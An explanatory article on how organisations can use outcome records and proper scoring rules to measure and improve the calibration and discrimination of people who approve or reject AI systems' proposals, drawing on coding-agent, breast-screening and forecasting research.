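# Using outcome records to calibrate human reviewers of AI recommendations

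## What is an outcome record, and what could it teach a reviewer?

An outcome record is a log of a decision, the judgement someone stated when making it, and what happened afterwards. Weather forecasters and breast-screening services have used such records for decades. AI has created a new use for them, because in many workplaces an AI system now recommends an action or an answer (the proposal) and a person (the reviewer) approves or rejects it. The result appears minutes or years later, depending on the job. If the organisation records that result next to the reviewer's original opinion, the reviewer could learn which proposals to trust.

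Practice alone does not guarantee good judgement. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) cites a 1923 study in which Wallace found that corn judges' predictions of relative yield correlated only 0.2 with the actual yield. Later researchers reported similar weaknesses in doctors, business people and clinical psychologists, though the results varied with the field and the measure of accuracy.

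### Software changes and breast screening

Coding agents are AI systems that write program changes on their own. They submit their work as pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a software project can merge into its code or turn down. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Merge rates ranged from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex.

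It takes more work to establish what happened after the merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged AI-written pull requests for 30 days each. For 22.9% of the merges, they found a later change in the same project that was labeled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. But two changes can edit the same file for unrelated reasons, so two of the researchers judged a sample of the pairs by hand, and a language model judged the rest. Only 4.5% of the merges had a follow-up that corrected something the merge itself had introduced. About half of the fixes came within the first week.

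A reviewer who expects one merge in twenty to go wrong is about right if failure is defined strictly (4.5%), but much too optimistic if it is defined loosely (22.9%). So the organisation has to set a definition of failure, and a time limit, before it logs the first judgement. The record will still miss some failures. The 4.5% is a minimum, because the search could not find fixes that came after 30 days or that changed only other files.

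Public code archives also lack the stated judgement. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of AI-written pull requests have no recorded human review, and a merge records approval but not how sure the reviewer was. The approval rate is a poor substitute. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask permission before running individual commands. That rate alone can't show whether nearly all the commands are safe or few people read the prompts. Anthropic also had a clearly dangerous command planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped it 13.6% of the time. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic published the figure in support of an automatic check that it was making the default, so the figure may overstate how careless people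 are with their own projects.

Breast screening offers a fuller record. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on twelve German sites where radiologists could use software with a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the region, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion. Among 260,739 women screened with this support, radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. Of the accepted alerts, 541 led to a recall for further tests and 204 (19%) to a diagnosis of cancer.

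Here a failed proposal is a false alarm, and the further tests reveal it fairly soon. If the radiologist dismisses an alert, the woman doesn't get those tests unless the second radiologist who reads her images raises the case. If she does have cancer, it may not be found until years later.

English screening services actively look for those late results. The national guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), defines an interval cancer as one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, usually three years later. About 3 in every 1,000 women screened have an interval cancer, while screening finds cancer in about 9. At least two reviewers then re-examine the earlier images. In roughly 80% of cases they see no cancer, in 13% the signs are so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in 7% most readers would have caught them. The 80% can't teach a reviewer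 to read mammograms better, because the images showed no cancer to find.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate skills in estimating the probability that a proposal will fail. A reviewer is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 10% of the proposals they give a 10% chance of failure do fail. Discrimination, also called resolution, is the ability to give higher failure probabilities to the proposals that fail than to those that succeed.

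Stone and Opel use an example from Liberman and Tversky to distinguish calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. A doctor puts the chance that a newborn is a boy at 50% every time. Half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless because boys and girls all get the same number. A second doctor makes bolder forecasts and is often wrong, even when claiming to be 100% sure of a boy. This doctor is overconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated. But boys are much more common among the babies given a 100% chance of being a boy than among those given 0%, so the forecasts provide some information about which babies are boys.

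In *External Correspondence* (1982), the psychologist J. Frank Yates concludes that discrimination is a more fundamental skill than calibration, which he treats as a matter of putting the right numerical labels on one's forecasts. In his example, two market analysts forecast whether share prices will rise, and each only ever says 20% or 70%. Prices rise on 20% of the occasions when Analyst A says 20%, and on 70% of those when A says 70%, so A is perfectly calibrated. With Analyst B, prices always rise after a forecast of 20% and never after one of 70%. B is very badly calibrated, but an investor should still hire B, buy whenever B says 20% and sell whenever B says 70%.

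The example is a little too simple, because the investor can profit from B only after comparing enough past forecasts with their results to notice that B's forecasts are reversed. Someone who took B's numbers at face value would lose everything. So B is useful only with an outcome record, or something like one. B also gets a perfect score for resolution because the formal measure ignores direction, but we would want a reviewer of AI proposals to give the high numbers to the proposals that fail.

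Yates was arguing against the field's concentration on calibration. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), for instance, surveyed research on calibration alone. There is good reason to care about calibration, because people act on stated probabilities, often without a chance to find out how often events that a particular forecaster gave a 20% probability have happened.

### Three kinds of feedback

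Reviewers can learn from a record only after someone turns it into feedback. Stone and Opel, building on work by Benson and Önkal, distinguish three forms of feedback.

Outcome feedback is information about whether a particular judgement was correct. For example, a programmer learns that a change they approved on Monday needed a repair on Thursday. An outcome record provides this feedback one case at a time, with no further work.

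Performance feedback is information about how accurate a person's judgements have been overall, for example that they have been overconfident, and producing it requires adding up many cases. US federal regulations (eCFR) require mammography clinics to produce such feedback by auditing their results at least once a year. The audit includes how many of the women with a positive reading received a cancer diagnosis within a year of the mammogram. A designated physician must then give colleagues their own results and those of the whole clinic. *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2005) explains that inspectors check that the clinic has a system for matching positive mammograms to laboratory findings. This record therefore centres on positive readings.

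Environmental feedback is information about the cases and what distinguishes them. For example, Stone and Opel describe telling a doctor that a high fever goes with pneumonia, which is a fact about the disease and doesn't depend on the doctor's forecasts. The English reviews of interval cancers come close to this, because readers study images in which early cancer was faintly visible. The guidance in *Breast screening* says these sessions improve readers' skill at detecting small cancers, but it includes no measurements.

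Performance feedback should help with calibration and environmental feedback with discrimination, and Stone and Opel found this pattern when they trained students to date works of art. Reviewers who learn that they are overconfident can correct for it by moving every estimate towards the middle, but knowing this doesn't help them pick out the proposal that will fail.

Environmental feedback is also the hardest of the three to get out of a log. Some features have to be associated with failure, the log has to contain them, and somebody has to find out which they are. The software data are mixed on whether such features exist. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges that later needed a fix with those that did not, using four signals available at the time of the merge: how long the review took, how many commits (saved steps of work) the request contained, how much the code changed after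 submission, and how many review items it drew. Across all projects together, the two groups looked almost the same. Within a single project, the number of commits stood out. A request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, which would be useful to tell a reviewer. The code itself may be more informative than these four signals. The same researchers cite a model by Rahman and Shihab that reads the changes and predicts which ones people will later modify. Given one change that was later modified and one that was not, it ranks the modified one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is still well short of what a reviewer would need to catch most failures.

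### One thousand proposals

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two skills. A reviewer receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 would fail if carried out, so the base rate of failure is 5%. The reviewer approves 930 and rejects 70, as follows.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 30 | 930 |
| Rejected | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

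This reviewer has some ability to tell bad proposals from sound ones. Of the proposals the reviewer rejected, 29% would have failed, compared with 3.2% of those approved. Rejecting 70 proposals at random would stop three or four of the 50 failures on average, while this reviewer stops 20. However, the reviewer also rejects 50 sound proposals.

A log of approvals shows only the top row, the 900 and the 30. The organisation can count its 70 rejections, but it cannot split them into 50 and 20, because nobody carries out rejected proposals, so they produce no results. Without that split, it cannot calculate the totals of 950 and 50, or the base rate. It also cannot assume that the rejected proposals were bad. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected AI-written pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and could attribute only 126 to a clear failure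 by the agent. The agent was not to blame in another 110, and they could not classify the remaining 117.

Now suppose the reviewer had put the risk of failure at 1% for each approved proposal and 60% for each rejected one. In the log, 3.2% of approved proposals failed, so performance feedback would show the reviewer that approvals fail about three times as often as estimated. The reviewer then raises the 1% estimate to 3%, but a log of approvals can't correct the 60%. The estimate for approved proposals is now close to the actual rate, but the reviewer still rejects the same 70 proposals and lets the same 30 failures through.

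Believable numbers can still change what the organisation does. If a failure is 40 times as bad as losing a sound proposal, approving makes sense only when the chance of failure is below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. All 930 approvals look fine at the stated risk of 1%, but at the true risk of 3.2% none of them should go ahead without another check. The corrected figure is for the whole group, however, and doesn't show which 30 approvals are the failures. A reviewer who responded by rejecting another 70 proposals, without knowing which were weaker, would on average stop two more failures and lose 68 sound proposals.

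With better discrimination, the reviewer might make the same 70 rejections but stop 35 failures and lose 35 sound proposals. The reviewer would still approve 930 proposals, but only 15 of them would fail, half as many as before. This requires the reviewer to rank the proposals differently, which means noticing something about them that went unnoticed before. The question is whether outcome records can teach reviewers to do that, or only to give more accurate probabilities for decisions they would have made anyway.

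## How is a reviewer's judgement scored against what happened?

An organisation needs a score that shows whether a reviewer has learned from outcome records to rank proposals better, or only to attach better numbers to them. The scores it can calculate depend on what the reviewer wrote down when deciding.

### Why a probability is worth more than a yes or no

The simplest record is a yes or a no, and the simplest score is the share of decisions that turned out right. That score can reward bad reviewing. The reviewer of the 1,000 proposals approved 900 sound ones and rejected 20 that would have failed, so 92% of the decisions were right. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be right 95% of the time.

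Counting right answers goes wrong here because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose a successful proposal brings a gain of B, a failed one causes a loss of L, and a rejected one brings nothing. If the probability of failure is p, then approving is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is above zero when

p < B / (B + L)

If L is four times B, the reviewer should approve whenever the risk of failure is below 1/5, or 20%. If L is 40 times B, the threshold is 1/41, or 2.4%, as in the earlier example.

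A reviewer's yes shows only that they thought the risk was below some threshold, not how far below or what the threshold was. Two reviewers who agree about a proposal's risk can give different answers because one is more afraid of failures. A stated probability separates the reviewer's estimate of the risk from their view of how bad a failure would be, so the organisation can apply its own threshold and change it later.

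Suppose the reviewer had used two ratings for the 930 approvals, with these results:

| Stated risk of failure | Approved | Failed | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 10 | 1.25% |
| 10% | 130 | 20 | 15.4% |
| All | 930 | 30 | 3.2% |

Suppose each success gains B and each failure loses 40B. Approving all 930 gains 900B and loses 1,200B, for a net loss of 300B. Approving only the 800 with the lower rating gains 790B and loses 400B, for a net gain of 390B. A log that records the same yes for all 930 gives no way to pick out the other 130. But if each failure loses only 4B, the 130 are worth approving too, since they gain 110B and lose 80B.

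In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's view that forecasters who ignore uncertainty generally cause the largest possible loss of quality and value.

### Scores that reward honesty

Reviewers who state probabilities may give the number they expect to score best instead of the one they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained of this at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could find it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. Brier proposed a score that gives forecasters no reason to state a probability they don't believe.

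The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower is better. A proposal with a stated risk of 10% adds 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. (Brier's original formula added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its values are twice the modern ones.)

The proof that honesty pays takes a few lines. Say the reviewer believes the risk is p and writes down q. With probability p the proposal fails and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

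p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so any other answer makes the expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when only the honest forecast gives the best expected score.

Some sensible-looking scores discourage honest estimates. If the organisation used the plain difference between estimate and outcome instead of the squared difference, a reviewer who believed the risk was 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for writing 10% and only 0.10 for writing 0%. Over time, reviewers would learn to write 0% for everything they approve.

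The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reviewer gave to what actually happened, and values closer to zero are better. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalising confident mistakes more heavily. If a proposal fails after a reviewer put the risk at 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is −4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score is almost the same, at 0.998, but the logarithmic score is −6.9. At 0%, the logarithmic score is minus infinity, and the reviewer's average stays there however good later judgements are. An organisation that uses this score should therefore not let reviewers enter 0% or 100%.

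The proof also assumes that the judgement is scored whatever number the reviewer writes. If the organisation scored only the failures, reviewers would do best by always writing 100%. If a high number leads to a rejection, the proposal never produces an outcome and is left out of the average, so reviewers can protect their scores by rejecting anything they find hard to judge.

### Splitting the Brier score

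The reviewer's Brier score on the 930 approvals is 0.0293. A useful comparison is someone who can't tell the proposals apart and so gives every one the same risk. That person would do best by always giving the overall failure rate of 3.2%, which scores 0.0312. The reviewer beats this constant forecast by about 6%. (Reading each bare yes as a stated risk of 0% would give 0.0323, which is worse than the constant.) The 6% margin is small compared with the one in Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, where the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale and someone who repeated the actual frequency of rain each time would have scored 0.42.

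Murphy showed in 1973 how to break the score into parts. Group the proposals by stated risk, as in the table, and then

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall failure rate. It equals 0.0312, the score of the constant forecast, and depends on the proposals rather than the reviewer.

Resolution is the part of the score that measures discrimination. It is the squared difference between each group's failure rate and the overall rate, averaged over all the proposals. The two groups failed at 1.25% and 15.4% and the overall rate was 3.2%, so resolution is 0.0024.

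Reliability is the part that measures calibration, and despite its name, lower is better. It averages the squared difference between the reviewer's estimate for each group and the group's actual failure rate (2% against 1.25%, and 10% against 15.4%), which comes to 0.0005. The three parts give 0.0312 − 0.0024 + 0.0005 = 0.0293.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out a more intuitive way to get the same numbers. If we replace each stated risk with its group's actual failure rate, every 2% becomes 1.25% and every 10% becomes 15.4%. The score improves from 0.0293 to 0.0288, and that improvement is the reliability term. The resolution is the difference between 0.0288 and the constant forecast's score of 0.0312.

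The organisation can make this replacement itself, in a spreadsheet, without teaching the reviewer anything. Zhu and Ebert write that statistical correction can in principle always fix the reliability of weather forecasts, but it cannot improve their resolution. In a series of 85 forecasts in Brier's data, it rained only half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more, and anyone who knew this could have corrected for it.

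The correction is a little less effective than it looks, because past failure rates are partly due to luck. Ten failures among 800 could easily have been seven or fourteen. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that calculating the split from a sample gives too favorable an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach.

Even if the numbers are accurate, perfect calibration would only raise this reviewer's margin over the constant forecast from 6% to 8%. Any further improvement has to come from resolution, and no reviewer could achieve perfect resolution because some failures show no sign at the time of approval. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score can be split in this way into resolution and reliability terms.

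The uncertainty term is a reason not to compare raw scores between reviewers who get different work. If only 1% of the proposals a reviewer gets fail, writing 1% every time takes no skill but scores 0.0099, which looks three times as good as 0.0293.

### When the log holds only yes and no

Many organisations will have years of decisions without stated probabilities. Signal detection theory can still separate a reviewer's discrimination from their willingness to approve, using two rates. The hit rate is the share of failing proposals that the reviewer rejects, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects, here 50 of 950, or 5.3%.

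The theory supposes that each proposal gives the reviewer some impression of risk. For sound proposals these impressions follow a bell curve, and for failing proposals they follow the same curve shifted upwards. The reviewer rejects everything above a cut-off. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures discrimination. The position of the cut-off measures willingness to approve. The formula is

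d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.62) = 1.37.

Now compare two ways of stopping 35 failures instead of 20:

| Reviewer | Failures stopped (of 50) | Sound proposals rejected (of 950) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 50 | 1.37 |
| More cautious | 35 | 190 | 1.37 |
| Better at discriminating | 35 | 35 | 2.31 |

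The more cautious reviewer has only moved the cut-off, and is no better at telling which proposals are bad. An organisation that looked only at how many failures were stopped would rate both improvements equally. However, the bell curves are an assumption that can't be tested with a single pair of rates.

A log of approvals isn't enough to calculate either rate, because both need all four cells of the original table and the log doesn't show how many of the 70 rejected proposals would have failed. If all 70 would have failed, the reviewer caught 70 of 100 failures and rejected no sound proposals. If none would have, the reviewer caught none of the 30 failures and rejected 70 sound proposals. In either case, the log would show 930 approvals, 30 of which failed.

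A reviewer's stated probabilities can also be used to test how well they rank approvals by risk. Across pairs of one failed and one successful approval, the reviewer rated the failed one as riskier 77% of the time, counting ties as half (guessing gives 50%). This test needs no rejected proposals, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's judgement of the cases they turned down, which may well include their best decisions.

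### Which score suits which threshold

The reviewer's ratings beat the constant forecast by 6% on the Brier score and by 15% on the logarithmic score (−0.121 against −0.143). Both figures are correct, but they come from different proper scores, of which there are infinitely many. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Healy, presents a theorem of Savage and Schervish by which any convex curve produces a proper score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper with the complete characterisation.

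*A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989) shows how proper scores differ. A proper score is a weighted total of the losses that hypothetical organisations would suffer if they acted on the forecasts, with one organisation for every threshold t between 0 and 100%. Each organisation approves a proposal when the reviewer's stated risk is below its own t. It loses 1 − t when it approves a failure and t when it rejects a sound proposal. The ratio of these losses makes t the sensible threshold.

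If a proposal with a stated risk of q fails, every organisation with a threshold above q has approved it. Their losses, weighted equally, add up to (1 − q)²/2, which is half the Brier score. If the proposal succeeds, every organisation with a threshold below q has wrongly rejected it, and their losses add up to q²/2. So the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so an organisation with a threshold of 2.4% counts about ten times as much as one with a threshold of 50%.

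An organisation with a threshold of 20% gains nothing from the reviewer's ratings, because it would approve all 930 proposals whether it used the ratings or the constant 3.2%. An organisation with a threshold of 2.4% would approve nothing if it relied on the constant, and gains 390B by using the ratings instead. The 6% understates the ratings' value to this second organisation, because most of the thresholds in the Brier score's average lie above 10%, where these ratings make no difference.

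When failures are rare and expensive, the logarithmic score therefore seems the better summary, and the gain at the organisation's own threshold is better still. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, prefers the logarithmic score for other reasons. It ranked forecasters better than the quadratic (Brier) score did, and in many situations it was the least affected when people don't value each extra dollar equally.

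### Does paying for honest probabilities work?

The proof shows that honesty gives the best expected score, but not that people will notice this or care about their expected score. Brier thought a little experience would convince forecasters that they could not improve their scores by being dishonest. Economists have since tested similar ideas with money.

When people are paid by the Brier score, someone who dislikes risk can make their pay steadier by moving their answer towards 50%. The binarised scoring rule is meant to avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that honesty is best for anyone who wants to maximise their overall chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn with odds the students knew,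 for example 3 in 10 for red, and the students had to report the chance that it was red. The correct answer was on the screen.

One group could see, for every answer they considered, the chance of winning $8 under each outcome, and 41.5% of their answers were wrong. A second group knew only that accurate answers gave the best chance of winning, and 21.7% of their answers were wrong. When the odds were not 50:50, 28% of the first group's answers moved towards 50%, compared with 6% of the second group's. Under the plain quadratic rule, false reports also rose when people saw the payoffs, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

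The incentive was weak near the truth because of the (q − p)² term in the proof. An answer ten points off lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth about eight cents on an $8 prize. Some students also wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. For a reviewer of AI proposals, a change that barely affects the score can still reverse the decision. Writing 10% instead of 2% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0064, but at a threshold of 2.4% it turns an approval into a rejection.

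Another version of the experiment is closer to an outcome record. Sixty students saw no payoffs in advance, but after every round they learned which urn had been used and what chance of winning their answers had earned. False reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two, although Brier had expected experience to reduce them. Danz and colleagues describe this as a growing pull towards the centre, which doesn't really fit their own breakdown. When the odds were uneven in the last two rounds, 27.5% of answers had moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the middle. Feedback on the payoffs made answers less honest, but it is unclear in which direction it pushed them.

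*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the centre bias. Because it used the same data, it can't show whether the bias would appear elsewhere.

New data from Ohio State University suggest that most people report honestly out of habit and that the scoring rule has little to do with it. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel had students answer alone and also in pairs who could discuss their answers in a chat window. When 12 of 20 marbles in a jar were red, 97% of individuals under the binarised rule correctly reported 60%, compared with 92% of those who saw no payoffs. The chats contained little sign of people deliberately distorting their answers. Healy and Kagel also tried a rule that rewards exaggeration. Under that rule the best answer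 to the same question was 100%, but 90% of individuals still reported 60%.

Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh screen distracted people with payoffs that changed as they moved a slider. They also ask readers not to call their work a failed replication, because the participants, screens and instructions all differed.

Reviewing a proposal is much harder than copying 60% from a screen, and the results on hard questions are mixed. After seeing one marble drawn from an unknown jar, 73% of the pairs who saw no payoffs gave a wrong probability, compared with 60% under the binarised rule. But on a question about an average, 18% of those who saw no payoffs were wrong, compared with 46% under the binarised rule.

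It is also unclear whether paying for accuracy is necessary. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and two incentive schemes when people reported probabilities they had been given. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon made a later comparison in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. According to a summary from their research centre, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the binarised rule produced systematically larger errors than simply asking, even among people who were good with numbers. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, support the binarised rule over the quadratic rule, but not over no incentive.

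The two sides agree more about practice than about the experiment. Healy and Kagel would explain the payment rule in the instructions, tell people that honesty maximises their expected earnings, and keep the payoffs off the decision screen. In the Pittsburgh experiment, a short description of the rule without figures also kept false reports down, at 24.5%. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about relying on incentives that work best when people don't look at them closely. Their *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) concludes that the most popular methods discourage honest answers. They suggest asking coarser questions with clearer rewards, such as whether the chance is above the cut-off that matters for the decision. An organisation could, for example, ask a reviewer whether the risk exceeds 2.4%. That question would be easier to answer, but the organisation could not change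 its threshold later.

A leaderboard would be worse than any of these payments. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) describes earlier work showing that forecasters who compete for rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and cites a basketball forecasting contest as a real case. Suppose two reviewers each rate the same 20 proposals in a month, and every proposal has a 1.25% risk of failure. One honestly writes 1.25% each time and the other writes 0%. The honest reviewer has the better expected Brier score, but the other reviewer comes first if nothing fails that month, which has a 78% chance of happening.

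## Does feedback make people better calibrated?

Even an honest reviewer can be wrong about how often proposals fail. Feedback often corrects this quickly, but mainly by making overconfident people less confident.

### The first round of feedback does most of the work

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

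The trainees answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. They received performance feedback rather than outcome feedback, meaning they learned how their confidence compared with their accuracy but not which answers were right.

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same researchers retested 15 of the trainees on 500 questions, three months to a year later. The trainees were still better calibrated than 12 untrained people, with an average reliability term of 0.0055 compared with 0.0118 (lower is better). They had also become more careful about claiming certainty. They said they were 100% sure of 10% of their answers, and 96% of those were right, compared with 22% and 85% for the untrained people.

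However, the trainees were no better at noticing which questions were hard. Participants overall got 81% of the easier half of the questions right and 58% of the harder half. Ideally, their confidence would have dropped by as much as their accuracy. The trainees' confidence dropped by only 30% as much as their accuracy, and the untrained people's by 37%, which isn't a significant difference. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that the trainees may have been lucky with the test. They got 67% of the questions right, the same as in their last round of training, so the level of confidence they had learned still suited their accuracy.

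This could be a problem for reviewers of AI proposals. If the organisation switches to a new model and the failure rate falls from 5% to 1%, reviewers who learned how cautious to be from the old model will be too cautious.

The same study included eight people who had read the research on overconfidence, among them Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. All eight were underconfident, by an average of 7 percentage points, and they were no better calibrated overall than the untrained group. They were better than the others at noticing differences in difficulty, but still not good enough. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the project's final report, calls their lower average confidence a "technical correction" and argues that greater sensitivity requires a change in how people think. It also concludes from earlier studies that intensive training with personal feedback works, but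 that simply warning people about overconfidence does not.

### Outcome feedback on inflation forecasts

In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022), participants made forecasts for 20 unnamed countries. For each country, they saw ten years of inflation figures, forecast the next year's figure, and gave the probability that their forecast would be within 20% of the true number. For the first ten countries, one group saw the true figure after each forecast and the other group did not. Neither group received feedback on the last ten.

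The averages over all 20 countries were as follows:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of inflation (percentage points) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Random scatter in forecasts (percentage points) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Overall error (percentage points) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence | 48% | 58% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 24 | 33 |
| Brier score of the confidence ratings | 0.29 | 0.35 |

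People who received feedback overestimated inflation less, but their forecasts also became more erratic, so they were no closer to the truth on average. Niu and Harvey think that the true figures made inflation look more volatile than people had assumed, and that people imitated this volatility in their next forecasts. They point out that averaging several people's forecasts removes scatter but not a shared bias. Averaging can't help an organisation where one person decides on each proposal, because there is only one judgement.

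The confidence ratings did improve overall, though both groups would have done better by saying 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The feedback seems to have worked partly by stopping confidence from growing. Average confidence stayed at about 48% with feedback, but without it rose from 56% in the first half to 60% in the second, although the forecasts were no more accurate. Reviewers who approve proposals for months without learning the outcomes may likewise become more confident just from practice.

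The benefits lasted through the second half of the experiment, when nobody received feedback. Niu and Harvey conclude that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they knew they would see the answer. But they don't know whether the effect would last after a gap of hours or days.

A second experiment, with 388 people in the analysis, varied the amount of feedback. Over the first ten forecasts, some participants received it after every forecast, some after every second and some after every fifth, so the last group received it only twice. Receiving feedback twice was as good as receiving it ten times, for both bias and overconfidence. Showing people the plain result after every forecast again increased the scatter (0.76 compared with 0.71 without feedback). Summaries that stated the average error, such as "you overestimated by 0.52% on average", did not clearly increase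 it. But people who received summaries were about 5 points more overconfident than those who received plain results, so it isn't obvious which kind of feedback an organisation should prefer.

Niu and Harvey found that feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount on easy and hard countries. People had learned how often forecasts like theirs were right on average, but not which forecasts were more likely to be wrong. That would explain why two rounds were enough, since people can learn an average quickly and gain little from hearing it again.

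*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) gives a theoretical reason why even a faultless reasoner can need feedback on outcomes. Suppose a reviewer starts work with a new AI system and thinks it equally likely that 1% or 9% of its proposals fail. The reviewer then estimates a 5% chance of failure for each proposal, despite knowing that the long-run rate will be either 1% or 9%. After seeing enough outcomes, the reviewer can tell which rate is correct. Without such feedback, a consistent reasoner expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. This reviewer doesn't regard the proposals as independent, because each outcome is evidence about the failure rate of the whole system.

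On this view, outcome feedback is valuable because it gives the reviewer information about the AI system, so the reviewer would need more feedback whenever the system changed. Kadane and Lichtenstein themselves doubted that training people to be calibrated was worthwhile.

### A course for intelligence analysts

Companies now sell calibration training. Hubbard Decision Research offers a three-to-four-hour online course with 200 test questions, the same number as in one of the 1980 training sessions. After each test, trainees see the right answers and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. They also learn to check their confidence by choosing between two imaginary bets. One pays $1,000 if their answer is right, and the other pays the same if they win on the spin of a wheel, with odds equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence.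 In another exercise, they assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* enthusiastically describes one of the company's webinars, where two participants began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated on the final set of questions. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested the online course more carefully. Seventy Canadian analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities before and after taking it. Each time, they answered 20 questions by giving a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. They answered another 20 by deciding whether a statement comparing two cities was true and saying how confident they were.

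The analysts were badly overconfident about their ranges at first, and the course helped a lot. They started out underconfident about the true-or-false statements and became more so after the course. If we ignore the direction of the errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 33 percentage points to 19. Their average bias over both kinds of question fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1, but this overstates the improvement because overconfidence on the ranges was cancelling out underconfidence on the statements.

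Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general but no better at judging how much they knew. If that judgment had improved, the analysts should have become less confident about the ranges and more confident about the statements, but they became less confident about both. The course may encourage this, because it covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence and teaches people to start with extremely wide ranges.

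Kelly and Mandel also point out that improvement on one task was unrelated to improvement on the other. But in principle, a general loss of confidence should produce a correlation too, since analysts who became much more cautious about ranges should also have become more cautious about statements. The correlation between the two changes in bias was −0.10, close to zero. With only 20 questions of each kind per test, chance could hide a real connection. The analysts may also have learned a separate lesson for each kind of question, such as to widen their ranges. Without a control group, we can't be sure how much of either change was due to the course.

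### What lower confidence does to approvals

Suppose a course like this makes the reviewer from the earlier example less confident that proposals will succeed. The reviewer's average rating on the 930 approvals, 3.1%, was about right, but the reviewer was slightly too pessimistic about the 800 rated at 2% and too optimistic about the 130 rated at 10%.

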